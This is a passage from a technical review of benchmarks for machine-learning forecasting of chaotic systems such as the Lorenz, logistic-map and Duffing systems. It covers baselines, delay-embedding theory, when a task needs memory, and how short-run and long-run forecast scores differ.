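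Wringe and colleagues recommend reporting the error from simply repeating the last value, because researchers often count any error below 100% as a success. On a standard series of sunspot numbers, this baseline has an error of 40%. Köster and Uchida don't include it in their comparison, so their average over eight systems mixes series that are easy to predict fairly well one step ahead with series that require learning. Some networks have the baseline built in. Churchill and Xiu, for example, often have the network output only the change since the last value, so an output of zero repeats that value.

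Whether finer sampling helps depends on what else stays fixed. *PhyxMamba* (2025) gave a state-space model 30 past values of Lorenz-96, a later Lorenz system with a ring of coupled variables, and varied the sampling interval from about 1/150 to 1/6 of a Lyapunov time. Forecasts got sharply worse at the coarse end, where the system changes too much between samples. They also got worse at the fine end, where 30 values span only a fifth of a Lyapunov time and don't determine the present state. *Information Criteria Fail for Dynamical Systems* (2025) found that an intermediate interval was also best for identifying which candidate model had produced a series, when the number of samples was fixed. When the observation time was fixed instead, finer sampling only helped, because it added data.

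The sampling interval has little effect on some forecasters. *Context parroting* (2025) tested several pre-trained forecasting models at 10, 30 and 50 points per Lyapunov time, and neither the results nor the ranking changed much.

### What the model gets to see

The next choice is which variables to show the network. Churchill and Xiu make three tasks from the same Lorenz setup by showing all three variables, only $x$ and $y$, or only $x$. In the last two cases the network also receives ten earlier samples. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*, showed their models one variable at a time because Chronos, the pre-trained forecaster they were studying, accepts only single series. When they gave the other models the full state, forecasts improved across all 135 systems.

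Many tests then add random noise to imitate measurement error, and its effect depends heavily on the sampling interval. Noise at a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, one of the levels in *Context parroting*, is nearly twice the typical change in the Lorenz $x$ over 0.01 time units. Two neighbouring readings are then little help in telling whether $x$ is rising or falling, so the model has to combine many readings. At a step of 0.05, the typical change is larger than the noise. Whether the model must predict the noisy value or the clean one also matters, since even a perfect model cannot predict fresh noise.

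Köster and colleagues normalise every variable of every series to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This leaves the Lyapunov exponents unchanged and stops the variables with the largest numbers from dominating the training error. The Lorenz variable $z$ reaches values above 40 and the logistic map never exceeds 1, but after normalising, a single value is rarely enough to identify its system, so a model that serves all the systems has to work that out from the sequence. A small drawback is that some information about the test part leaks into training if the mean and standard deviation come from the whole series.

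Finally, the values can enter the model as continuous numbers or as tokens, which are entries in a fixed list, like a language model's vocabulary. Chronos uses tokens. It rescales a series, then rounds each value to one of a limited set of levels. In a chaotic system, the rounding error grows like any other error. If a logistic-map series at $r = 4$ is rounded to 1,000 equally spaced levels, each value shifts by up to 0.0005, and an error of that size grows to about 0.5, half the width of the interval, after ten doublings. A model that relies on the latest token alone cannot forecast much further than that, however well it has learned the rule.

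### Splitting, training and running free

A model needs to be tested on data it hasn't seen in training. Zhang and Gilpin generated 20 trajectories per system, each 812 points long and starting at a random point on the attractor. The models trained on the first 512 points of each trajectory and were tested on the last 300, about ten Lyapunov times. Splitting by time suits chaotic systems because the later part of a trajectory never repeats the earlier part. It fails on a limit cycle, where the later part copies the training data, so a model of the undriven Van der Pol oscillator could pass by memorising one cycle. Testing whether the model has learned the equation requires new trajectories that start off the cycle. Churchill and Xiu test on 100 new starting states for each of their Lorenz tasks.

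Köster and Uchida join their eight series end to end and shift the result by one step to get the targets. They don't say in the main paper which part they held out for testing, but they mention held-out trajectories in the conference version.

In teacher forcing, the model predicts each next value from the true series, so the targets are the inputs shifted by one step. Its weakness is that the model's own errors never enter its input, so it isn't trained on the slightly wrong states that its predictions will later produce. Churchill and Xiu therefore let the network run on its own output for $K$ further steps during training and average the error over all of them. They recommend a $K$ of 5 to 10, because values from 1 to 3 didn't reliably stabilise long forecasts and values above 10 took more computing for no noticeable gain.

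A test can feed the model its own predictions or the true values, which correct any drift after one step. Recurrent models need a warm-up in both cases because their hidden state starts out empty. Reservoir researchers call this warm-up the washout. It is separate from the simulated system's start-up phase, and a test segment that doesn't directly follow the training data needs its own washout.

The two Köster studies show why it matters whether a model runs on its own predictions or receives the true series at each step. In the 2025 study, the models ran freely and mostly stayed accurate for one to six Lyapunov times. A model with a reservoir of only 50 nodes often jumped from one learned system to another in the middle of a run. An ordinary reservoir computer trained on all five systems at once gave no useful predictions. The 2026 study reports only one-step errors with the true series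 as input, so its results could not reveal such jumps.

### What Köster and Uchida found

Köster and Uchida compared ways of reading information out of a reservoir, in their case a simulated sheet in which the input spreads like heat. With fixed weights on readings from fixed points, the error levelled off at around 0.1. It fell below 0.01 when a small neural network recomputed the weights at every step, and reached about 0.001 with 256 readings when the network also chose where on the sheet to take them. Judging by the plot's axis, these are mean squared errors, although they are labelled normalised root-mean-square errors in the conference version's caption. The difference matters because a mean squared error of 0.01 is a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

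In an appendix they ran two baselines without the sheet. An ordinary two-layer network that received the current input and a few earlier ones did about as well as the best reservoir models. It got worse when the window grew beyond a moderate length, and its results varied a lot between runs, which they attributed to overfitting or too little training. An LSTM did slightly better than the best reservoir models with about as many trainable parameters, and was more stable.

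Köster and Uchida reply that their sheet is a first, unoptimised attempt and that other physical systems might do much better. That is a fair defence of their method, which they propose as a way of using physical devices. But if a short window of past values is enough for one-step prediction on all eight systems, a good score on this benchmark task is not evidence that a model has an unusual memory.

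### Defects in the task definitions

Many benchmarks leave out more than Köster and Uchida do. Wringe and colleagues compared six publications that use Mackey–Glass and found delays of 17, 18 and 30, while two publications did not report the delay. Training series ran from 500 to 21,000 steps, and the washout was 100 steps, 1,000 steps or unreported. The delay matters most, because at the usual settings the equation is periodic at a delay of 16, mildly chaotic at 17 and strongly chaotic at 30. Leon Glass and Michael Mackey's own encyclopaedia article on the equation gives two rates in the text that are a tenth of those in the captions, and with the values in the text the system settles to a fixed point.

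NARMA is a family of made-up equations in which the output depends on past inputs and outputs. The series sometimes grows without limit, and researchers prevent this by changing the coefficients, shrinking the inputs or squashing the output. Each fix changes the range of the series, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. For the Lorenz system, Wringe and colleagues print the first equation as $dx/dt = \sigma(x - y)$, with $x$ and $y$ the wrong way round. With that sign, a volume of starting states grows instead of shrinking, so the system has no attractor.

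They also warn against the opposite extreme, where everyone tests on exactly the same numbers, because models may then become good at only that one sequence. They advise varying the task on purpose and documenting every change.

Some benchmarks now share the materials needed to repeat their tests. Zhang and Gilpin published their forecasts and scripts along with the collection of systems. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) goes further by sharing Lorenz data and hiding the test set from entrants. *Divide-and-Conquer Modeling for the CTF-4-Science Lorenz Benchmark* (2026) says the framework aims to end ad hoc comparisons with weak baselines. *LSTM Variants for Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a competition built on the framework, with nine tasks. Each task fixes the training trajectory, the stretch of true values that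 starts the forecast, and the length of the free run, which is 1,000 or 10,000 steps. Some tasks change the system's parameters, and others start from a trajectory that the model didn't train on.

That settles most of the decisions for the Lorenz system, and the organisers plan to add equations that aren't chaotic. For the oscillators, authors can still publish without giving the equation, as Köster and Uchida did in March 2026.

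## When does the task need memory?

A model that sees the whole state without noise needs no memory, because the present state determines the next one, so a good score doesn't show what the model can remember. Churchill and Xiu (2022), in *Deep Learning of Chaotic Systems from Partially-Observed Data*, trained such a network on the Lorenz system. It had three hidden layers of 20 units and predicted the state 0.01 time units ahead from the current $x$, $y$ and $z$ alone. In a free run of 100 time units it soon left the true trajectory, but three measures of its chaos, including the Lyapunov exponent, were within 9% of the true values. An LSTM or a transformer might score better on the same data, but only by fitting the function from each state to the next more closely.

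A tester creates a need for memory by hiding part of the state, by adding noise, or both.

### How past values replace hidden ones

A single photograph of a pendulum hides its velocity, but two taken a moment apart reveal it. A delay embedding extends this trick to any system. Let $s_t$ be the state, and let $h$ be the rule that turns the state into the one number the model sees. The delay vector collects $n$ such numbers, spaced $\tau$ apart:

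$$\big(h(s_t),\; h(s_{t-\tau}),\; \dots,\; h(s_{t-(n-1)\tau})\big)$$

If no two states on the attractor produce the same vector of the last $n$ values, that vector identifies the state. The next value is then a fixed function of those $n$ values, and a model that learns this function can predict as well as one that is given every variable.

Floris Takens proved in 1981 that $2d+1$ successive values of an observed quantity are enough to determine the state on a smooth attractor of dimension $d$, provided that the system and the observation are typical. Stark (1999), in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing*, states exactly what "typical" means. If a pair of system and observation works, it still works after any small enough change, and if it fails, an arbitrarily small change can make it work.

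A closed loop, which has dimension 1, illustrates the reason for the doubling. With one value per state, the loop is flattened onto a line, and at least two states share almost every value. With two values, it becomes a curve in a plane. That curve may cross itself like a figure eight, and a small change to the curve moves the crossing without removing it. With three values, the loop is a curve in space, where a slight change separates the two strands.

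*Attractor Reconstruction I* (Sauer, 2006) gives a counting argument that works in any dimension. Covering an attractor of dimension $d$ with boxes of width $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ boxes, which form about $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ pairs. If the map into $n$ dimensions is randomly perturbed, two given boxes land on the same spot with probability about $\varepsilon^{n}$. The expected number of collisions is therefore about $\varepsilon^{n-2d}$, which goes to zero as the boxes shrink whenever $n > 2d$.

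The same count holds for fractal attractors if their dimension is measured by box counting, as Casdagli, Sauer and Yorke (1991) proved. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, calculated from its Lyapunov exponents as $2 + 0.905/14.57$. Twice that is 4.12, so five past values of a typical observation identify the state. The state of the Mackey–Glass equation is a whole stretch of past values, yet Sauer puts the dimension of its attractor at about 3.5 for a delay of 30 and 7.1 for a delay of 100, so eight and fifteen values are enough, respectively.

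These numbers are safe upper limits, and fewer values often work. *On the Shroer-Sauer-Ott-Yorke predictability conjecture for time-delay embeddings* (2021) proves that about half as many are enough if we ignore exceptional states that a random trajectory has no chance of hitting. For Lorenz, that means three values.

### What the theorems leave open

Takens' theorem allows almost any spacing $\tau$, but a few choices fail completely. If the spacing equals one lap of the Van der Pol oscillator, all the values in a delay vector are the same, so the vector holds no more information than a single reading. A spacing of half a lap also fails. The loop is symmetric, so $x$ half a lap ago was exactly $-x$, and the vector is $x, -x, x, \dots$ whether the oscillator is rising or falling. The theorem excludes both cases by requiring the set of states that return to themselves after $p$ samples to have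 a dimension below $p/2$, a condition that *On the regularity of time-delayed embeddings with self-intersections* (2025) restates. A loop has dimension 1, so it breaks the condition at $p = 1$ (a full lap) and $p = 2$ (half a lap) and meets it from $p = 3$ on.

Takens' theorem also assumes exact readings. In *Stabilizing Embedology*, Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues (2016) point out that a valid delay embedding can put neighbouring states far apart and distant states close together, so a small error in a reading can become a large error in the inferred state. They look for conditions under which the embedding roughly preserves distances, which is a stricter requirement than Takens'.

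Under noise, the spacing starts to matter everywhere. García, Félix and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Stochastic embeddings of dynamical phenomena through variational autoencoders*. If $\tau$ is very small, the values in a vector are almost equal and noise hides the differences between them. If it is very large, chaos makes the values nearly unrelated, and the function that links them to the state becomes very complicated. The number of values also involves a compromise, according to *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* (Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete, 2024). Too few values amplify the noise, and too many fold the attractor into more dimensions than it needs, which makes the data harder to model.

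The theorem proves that the function exists but does not construct it. It also does not guarantee that a network can learn the function. *A sliding mode observer perspective on chaos synchronisation of turbulent flows* (2026) writes out the Lorenz equations in terms of $x$ and its derivatives, and the result is unwieldy even though the system has only three variables and two quadratic terms.

A result about "typical" observations covers almost all of them, but the one a benchmark uses, usually a single variable of the system, may be an exception.

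### What each system hides

In the logistic map the present value is the whole state, as long as $r$ is the same in every series. A tester can hide $r$ by drawing a new one for each series. Two clean values then reveal it:

$$r = \frac{x_{t+1}}{x_t(1-x_t)}$$

A model that reads 0.3 and then 0.819 from the logistic map can work out that $r = 0.819/0.21 = 3.9$, and that the next value is $3.9 \times 0.819 \times 0.181 \approx 0.578$. Any two consecutive values give $r$, so the latest two are all the model needs. The map sends both $x$ and $1-x$ to the same value, so it has no inverse, which the usual embedding theorem requires. *Predicting dynamical systems with too few time-delay measurements* (2024) shows that an inverse is needed to recover the state but not to predict the series.

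A model that sees only the position of the Van der Pol oscillator lacks its velocity. On the limit cycle, the oscillator passes each position twice per lap, once rising and once falling, so the model needs to know only which direction it is moving. Two readings a short time apart are enough to determine this.

The driven Duffing oscillator hides a velocity and the phase of the push. Rearranging its equation shows how a model could find the phase:

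$$\gamma\cos(\omega t) = \frac{dy}{dt} + \delta y + \alpha x + \beta x^3$$

Three close readings of the position give $x$, the velocity $y$ and the acceleration, and these give the value of the cosine forcing term. But a cosine takes each value twice per cycle, so the model needs a fourth reading to tell the two phases apart.

Takens' theorem doesn't cover this case, because a typical observation of the enlarged system would depend directly on the phase, and a measurement of the mass's position does not. Stark proved a separate version for driven systems. If the phase is unknown, $2m+3$ values are enough, where $m$ is the number of variables in the driven part. Duffing has $m=2$, so seven values are enough, or five if the model receives the phase as an input. The seven-value guarantee fails when a small whole number of samples fits exactly into one or more cycles of the driving force. Many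 laboratories deliberately sample once per cycle, but the phase is then the same at every reading, so five values are enough again.

A model given only the driving force could not recover the motion of the mass, because the force repeats regularly while the mass moves chaotically, as *Assessing observability of chaotic systems using Delay Differential Analysis* (2020) notes.

The Lorenz system depends most on the choice of variable. From $x$ alone, the first two equations give the other variables in turn:

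$$y = x + \frac{1}{\sigma}\frac{dx}{dt}, \qquad z = \rho - \frac{1}{x}\left(\frac{dy}{dt} + y\right)$$

So $x$ and its first two derivatives determine the whole state, which agrees with the count of three. This fails at $x = 0$, which the system crosses each time it changes wings, because the formula for $z$ divides by $x$. *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* (2023) finds the same problem in simulation, with errors in the reconstructed state growing as $x$ approaches zero. Adding the third derivative removes the problem except where $y$ is also zero. There $z$ decays at a known rate, so the error in an estimate of $z$ shrinks over time.

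The same formulas show how much noise in $x$ can distort an estimate of $z$. Suppose a model reads $x$ every 0.01 time units with a random error of 0.01, about one eight-hundredth of the standard deviation of $x$, and estimates the rates of change from its last three readings. At $x = 10$ the error in $z$ is about 2.6, or 30% of the standard deviation of $z$. At $x = 1$ the error is ten times larger, which makes the estimate useless. A model can avoid most of this error by using more readings over a longer period.

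### Lorenz seen through $z$

Memory of past $z$ values cannot distinguish mirror-image Lorenz trajectories on opposite wings, because the system's symmetry gives them the same $z$. Ma, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Parallel BiLSTM-Transformer networks for forecasting chaotic dynamics*. They gave three networks ten past values of one Lorenz variable and trained them to output the other two. The networks were a transformer, an LSTM that reads its window in both directions, and a combination of the two. They sampled the system every 0.06 time units and used 4,000 points for training and 500 for testing.

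With $x$ as the input, the LSTM and the combined network predicted $y$ and $z$ almost perfectly, with errors around 0.01, while the transformer's predictions were visibly off. The results were similar with $y$ as the input, but all three networks failed with $z$. When Ma and colleagues instead had the networks predict only the absolute values of $x$ and $y$ from $z$, they succeeded again.

The third Lorenz equation gives the product $xy$ from $z$ and its rate of change, so a model that sees only $z$ can tell whether $x$ and $y$ have the same sign, but not the sign of either one. Knowing one sign would determine the other. Without it, $x$ is equally likely to be either of two opposite values, and the model minimizes squared error by predicting their midpoint, zero, at every step.

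Forecasting $z$ avoids this problem, since both mirror images have the same future $z$. Churchill and Xiu trained networks on each of the six subsets of one or two Lorenz variables, with ten earlier samples covering 0.1 time units. All six produced series with roughly the right statistics, and the one given only $z$ was among the accurate ones. So "Lorenz from $z$" can be easy or impossible, depending on what the model must output.

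*Testing Dynamical System Variables for Reconstruction* (2018) reports that a widely used algebraic index of how much a variable reveals about the state does not account for the Lorenz symmetry. A second statistic, which tests whether nearby points in the delay embedding correspond to nearby states, detects the symmetry.

### Noise turns the task into filtering

Once the readings contain noise, even a model that sees every variable benefits from the past, because the latest reading no longer gives the state exactly. The task becomes filtering, which means estimating the present state from noisy observations up to now. García and colleagues write the general set-up as

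$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}) + \epsilon_t, \qquad o_t = h(s_t) + \gamma_t$$

where $o_t$ is the reading, $\gamma_t$ is an error in the reading alone, and $\epsilon_t$ is a random kick to the system itself.

At each step, a filter applies the rule $f$ to its current estimate and then shifts the result towards the new reading. The more uncertain the estimate is relative to the reading, the larger the shift. The Kalman filter does this exactly for linear systems with Gaussian noise. It stores only the estimate and its uncertainty, so it can discard old readings. A recurrent network could in principle do the same with a fixed-size hidden state, while a transformer has to recombine the readings in its window at each step.

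Ostrow and colleagues gave transformers and LRUs only a noisy $x$ from the Lorenz system, so the models had to use past values both to filter out the noise and to make up for the unobserved $y$ and $z$.

Random kicks to the system are harder to handle than measurement errors. García and colleagues say that one variable of a randomly driven system has an infinite memory, so no finite window captures everything. They also say that no embedding theorem exists for such systems, though Stark, Broomhead and Davies (2003) had already proved some in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing*. In Sauer's account of the random case, the aim is to recover the state for one given history of kicks. A model doesn't know that history, so the infinite-memory claim is the relevant one for sequence prediction. García and colleagues add that the memory usually fades exponentially fast, so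 a long enough window loses very little.

### How long an observation stays useful

A reading tells a model where the system was. To use it now, the model must carry it forward through the rule, and chaos enlarges its error on the way. If the error starts at $e$ and the reading becomes useless at an error of $E$, its useful life is

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{E}{e}$$

Suppose a reading of the Lorenz system has an error of 0.1 and becomes useless once the error reaches 10, which is more than the standard deviation of $x$. With the Lyapunov exponent of 0.9056 that Ma and colleagues give, the error takes $T = \ln(100)/0.9056 \approx 5.1$ time units to grow that much, or about 100 samples at a step of 0.05. An older reading adds almost no information about the present state beyond the attractor's average behaviour.

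The table applies the same hundredfold growth to the systems in Köster and Uchida's benchmark, using the exponents and steps they list. Unlike theirs, the Van der Pol oscillator here has no driving force.

| System | Exponent | Step | Samples until an error grows 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map, $r = 4$ | 0.693 | 1 | 7 |
| Hénon map | 0.419 | 1 | 11 |
| Lorenz | 0.905 | 0.05 | 102 |
| Duffing | 0.177 | 0.11 | 237 |
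| Rössler | 0.071 | 0.27 | 240 |
| Mackey–Glass | 0.006 | 1 | 768 |
| Van der Pol, undriven | 0 | 0.20 | never |

The Duffing figure is uncertain, because the exponent of 0.42 implied by the earlier study from the same group would reduce it to about 100.

A reading loses most of its value well before it becomes useless. The best way to combine independent readings is to weight each by the inverse square of its error. If errors in the Lorenz system grew steadily at the average rate, and readings came every 0.05 time units, each reading would have about 8.7% less weight than the next. The weights of an endless series of past readings would then add up to only 11.5 times the weight of the newest one. The last 25 readings would supply 90% of that total, and the last 51 would supply 99%.

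On the logistic map at $r = 4$, an error doubles at each step, so a reading's weight drops by a factor of four for each step further back. The weights of an endless series of past readings add up to only a third more than the weight of the latest one, and perfect memory would reduce the error by about 13%. Eftekhari and colleagues found the same pattern in the geometry of embeddings. Adding more past values keeps improving the embedding for fairly predictable systems, but the improvement soon levels off for highly unpredictable ones.

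On a limit cycle, an error in the position along the loop doesn't grow, so a reading from 200 laps ago locates the oscillator as accurately as the latest one. All readings then have equal weight, and the error of their average falls in proportion to the inverse square root of their number. If each reading has an error of 0.1, a window of 100 readings reduces the error to about 0.01, and a memory of 10,000 readings reduces it to about 0.001.

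Old readings help only if the model knows the oscillator's speed very precisely, because errors in speed add up over time, as they do in a free run. If the model's period is wrong by one part in a thousand, it misplaces a reading from 100 laps ago by a tenth of a lap. Random kicks to the oscillator also make old readings less useful, because the kicks make its position along the loop drift.

### Which designs test long memory

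Noise-free tests with hidden variables need only a few recent values, so they test a model's ability to infer a state but not its long-term memory. Hiding more variables somewhat lengthens the history needed. For a 40-variable Lorenz-96 system in which the network saw only three variables, Churchill and Xiu used 100 past samples, covering one time unit, compared with ten for the original Lorenz system. They don't report whether a shorter history would have worked.

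On noisy chaotic series, a model benefits from a memory of moderate length, up to the useful life of a reading. Finer sampling puts more samples in that memory but doesn't make the task harder in this respect, because the memory still covers the same length of time. At a step of 0.01, the 5.1 time units of the Lorenz example contain about 500 samples instead of 100, but the motion is the same. If a model beats another on such a series by using 5,000 past samples, it is probably gaining something other than knowledge of the present state, such as a better estimate of the system's rule.

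Long memory helps when the hidden quantity stays fixed or changes predictably. In the noisy logistic map with a hidden $r$, each pair of neighbouring values gives a rough estimate of $r$. At $x = 0.5$, a reading error of 0.01 puts that estimate off by about 0.04, and averaging 100 such pairs reduces the error to about 0.004. Old pairs are as useful as new ones for estimating $r$, even though old values don't help locate the current $x$. The energy of a frictionless double pendulum is also constant, so old readings remain useful for estimating it. In the noisy driven Duffing oscillator, position readings stop helping to locate the current state within a few hundred samples, but they remain useful for estimating the phase of the driving force, because the force is exactly periodic.

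All of these tests require a model to remember one or two numbers for a long time, whereas a copying task requires it to remember many unrelated symbols.

The symmetry of the Lorenz system could supply a stricter test. Suppose the model sees the sign of $x$ once, at the start, then sees only $z$, and must report $x$ at every step. The current and recent values of $z$ determine the state up to a joint change of sign in $x$ and $y$. Because the trajectory is continuous, the sign of $x$ at one step then determines its sign at the next. A model could track which wing the trajectory is on throughout the series by remembering the sign and flipping it whenever $x$ passes through zero. If it missed one flip, every later answer would have the wrong sign until it made another mistake.

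## How are predictions scored?

A forecast of a chaotic series can be scored on how well it matches the individual values, which meteorologists call weather, or the system's general behaviour, which they call climate. A model can get one right without the other. Researchers have measures for both, but each is incomplete.

### Errors one step ahead

The simplest score is the mean squared error of one-step predictions, each made from the true past:

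$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}(\hat x_{t+1} - x_{t+1})^2$$

The score measures the error between the true value $x$ and the prediction $\hat x$, and training usually minimises the same quantity. It does not show how the model performs when it has to continue from its own predictions, and a very small value may only mean that the series barely changes between samples.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) deals with the second problem by comparing the model with a forecast that repeats the last value:

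$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|\hat x_{t+h} - x_{t+h}|}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}|x_i - x_{i-1}|}$$

The numerator is the average error over the $H$ forecast steps. The denominator is the average change between neighbouring values in the $n$ training samples, which is the error of predicting one step ahead by repeating the last value. A one-step forecast that scores below 1 beats that baseline. A longer forecast can score 2 or 3 and still be useful, because its error is averaged over many steps ahead while the baseline predicts only one.

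The baseline's strength also depends on the system and the sampling. Repeating the last value is a poor guess on the logistic map at $r = 4$, so always predicting 0.5 scores 0.77, which could be mistaken for skill. Always predicting the mean of the Lorenz $x$ scores roughly 20 at a step of 0.01 and roughly 4 at a step of 0.05, though the forecast is equally useless at both. A stronger baseline copies whatever followed the most similar earlier stretch of the series.

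A third common score, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), divides each error by the average size of the true and predicted values. Adding 100 to every value of a series would therefore lower the score without making the series easier to forecast. Gilpin's ranking of models was much the same under eight such scores, but all eight compare predicted and true values at the same moment, so their agreement is not evidence of how well the models reproduce long-run behaviour.

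### Errors along a free run

In a free run the error changes with the distance ahead, so researchers plot it against time. Heidenreich and colleagues scale the error in each of the $d$ variables by that variable's standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$E(t) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\hat x_i(t) - x_i(t)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

They average the curve over 100 starting states, since some parts of an attractor are easier to forecast from than others.

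A forecast that always gives the mean has an error of about 1 on this scale. The error is about $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ for a forecast that follows the right system but is no longer correlated with the true trajectory, because the difference between two independent values has twice the variance of one value. Even a perfect model of a chaotic system therefore eventually has a larger error than always predicting the mean.

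The valid prediction time avoids this by stopping the clock early. It is the time for which the error stays below a threshold $\varepsilon$, counted in Lyapunov times:

$$\text{VPT} = \lambda \cdot \max\{t : E(s) < \varepsilon \text{ for all } s \le t\}$$

Heidenreich and colleagues print a formula that divides by the exponent $\lambda$ instead of multiplying by it, which would give the wrong unit. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, while *Watch your neighbors* (2026) uses 0.3.

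If a forecast starts with a small error $e$ that grows at the average rate, its valid prediction time is about $\ln(\varepsilon/e)$ Lyapunov times, where $\varepsilon$ is the error threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore adds about half a Lyapunov time to every model's score, which is a small change for a forecast that lasts 14 Lyapunov times but a large one for a forecast that lasts only one.

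By the same formula, an initial error of 10% of the standard deviation reaches the 0.5 threshold after 1.6 Lyapunov times. Gilpin's best models averaged 14 Lyapunov times, which requires an initial error below a millionth of the standard deviation. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) accordingly warn in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that results of several Lyapunov times come only from noise-free simulations. They consider one Lyapunov time a good result on realistic data.

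The valid prediction time does not measure how a forecast behaves after its error crosses the threshold. It also has no natural unit for the Van der Pol oscillator, whose Lyapunov time is infinite, so counting oscillation periods is a sensible substitute.

### Measures of long-run behaviour

Long-run measures compare the attractors of the forecast and the true series rather than their values at each moment. They need long runs, and Durstewitz and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 to 10,000 steps after the start-up phase. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) runs each model from 500 starting states for 50 Lyapunov times and discards the first five of each run, which leaves 450,000 states to compare with the same number of true states.

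The most direct comparison asks how often the true system and the model visit each region. Researchers divide the state space into boxes and count the share of true states $p_k$ and generated states $q_k$ in each box $k$. They then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Durstewitz and colleagues call $D_{\text{stsp}}$:

$$D_{\text{stsp}} = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

One way to score a long prediction is to divide the system's state space into boxes and compare the shares of predicted and true points in each box. The score is zero when the shares are identical. It depends on the box size, so scores from different studies are often not comparable. With 30 divisions per variable, a three-variable system has 27,000 boxes, and a run of 10,000 steps leaves most of them empty. The Wasserstein distance needs no boxes. For a single variable, it is the average gap between values of equal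 rank after both sets are sorted. It works better when the predicted attractor has the right shape but is slightly shifted, but it has no upper limit, so a single score is hard to interpret.

Neither distance takes account of order. Shuffling a series leaves both unchanged.

The power spectrum does depend on order, because it records how strongly a series oscillates at each frequency. For spectra $f$ and $g$, each scaled to a total of 1, the Hellinger distance is

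$$H = \sqrt{1 - \int \sqrt{f(\omega)\,g(\omega)}\,d\omega}$$

One score measures the distance between the power spectra of the predicted and true series, from 0 for identical spectra to 1 for spectra with no frequency in common. Researchers usually smooth the spectra first, and the amount of smoothing affects the score. The spectrum omits the timing of the oscillations relative to each other, so a randomised series can have exactly the same spectrum as a chaotic one.

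A trained model's Lyapunov exponents are computed from its own equations by tracking how small differences grow along a free run. They measure how chaotic the model is, but not where its attractor lies. For example, the doubling rule for $m$ has the same exponent as the logistic map at $r = 4$, but its values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the logistic map's cluster near the two ends.

The fractal dimension comes from counting boxes. If covering an attractor takes $N_\epsilon$ boxes of width $\epsilon$, the dimension is

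$$d_{\text{box}} = \lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{\ln N_\epsilon}{\ln(1/\epsilon)}$$

Any closed loop has dimension 1, whatever its shape or speed, so a model of the Van der Pol oscillator could trace entirely the wrong loop and still match the true system's dimension.

Known equations allow one more measure, which is unavailable for real-world data. The tester takes a state from the model's free run, applies the true rule to it for one step, and compares the result with the model's own next state. *Hybridizing Traditional and Next-Generation Reservoir Computing* (2024) calls this the normalised map error. Unlike the ordinary one-step error, it tests the model at the states the model itself reaches. *Tailored Forecasting from Short Time Series via Meta-learning* (2025) notes that it requires the full state. It can also be misleading, because a model that comes to rest exactly on one of the Lorenz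 system's unstable resting points has a map error of zero, since the true system would also stay there.

### Why short-run and long-run scores come apart

The conflict is easy to calculate for the logistic map at $r = 4$, whose values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.354. The table compares three forecasts of 100 steps: a constant, the exact rule with a starting value that is wrong by one millionth, and random draws from the map's long-run distribution.

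| Forecast | Valid prediction time ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) | Normalised error over 100 steps | Distribution of values | Spectrum | Each value plotted against the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | wrong | wrong | one point |
| Exact rule, tiny starting error | 17 steps (12 Lyapunov times) | 1.3 | right | right | the parabola |
| Random draws | 0 | 1.4 | right | right | a shapeless cloud |

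The constant prediction has the lowest average error once the forecast is longer than about 35 steps. The random draws match the exact rule on distribution and spectrum, because the spectrum of the logistic map at this setting is flat, like that of noise. Only the valid prediction time and the plot of neighbouring values distinguish the exact rule from the others.

Training on squared error pushes models towards predicting a constant. Once the future is unpredictable, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible futures, which is a flat line. Similarly, zero is the prediction for $x$ that minimizes this error when a model sees only the Lorenz $z$.

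The opposite failure, a good short forecast that leads to the wrong attractor, has a different cause. Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, trained two reservoir computers with 300 units on the same kind of Lorenz data. Their settings differed only in the scale of the fixed random matrix, whose largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of 1.2 in the first computer and 1.45 in the second. Both initially forecast the series correctly. After about seven time units the first left the true trajectory but kept switching wings like the real system. The second settled into a repeating loop.

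| | True Lorenz system | First reservoir | Second reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest exponent | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Second exponent | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.1 |
| Third exponent | −14.6 | −10.5 | −9.9 |

Pathak and colleagues also repeated Lorenz's plot of each peak of $z$ against the one before, over 1,000 time units. The first reservoir's points matched the true ones, but its third exponent is far from the true value. They attribute this to the extreme thinness of the wings, which a model can blur without visibly changing the attractor. The fractal dimension calculated from the exponents does not reveal this error, since it is 2.09 for the first reservoir and 2.06 for the true system.

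A one-step test uses only true states, all of which lie on the attractor's thin wings. In a free run, small errors push the model's state off the wings, where it has seen no data. The true system quickly pulls such a state back, but the learned rule may push it further away. *Attractor Reconstruction by Machine Learning* (2018) lists three conditions that make short forecasts work and a fourth, a stability condition, that determines whether the long run resembles the true attractor. *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022) notes that this kind of instability may not harm short forecasts.

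Some methods add long-run statistics to the training objective. In *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors* (2023), models trained this way matched histograms and spectra much better but had slightly higher short-run error. The objective still included squared error because no other term enforced the step-by-step rule.

### Should forecasts be judged by the dynamics they recover?

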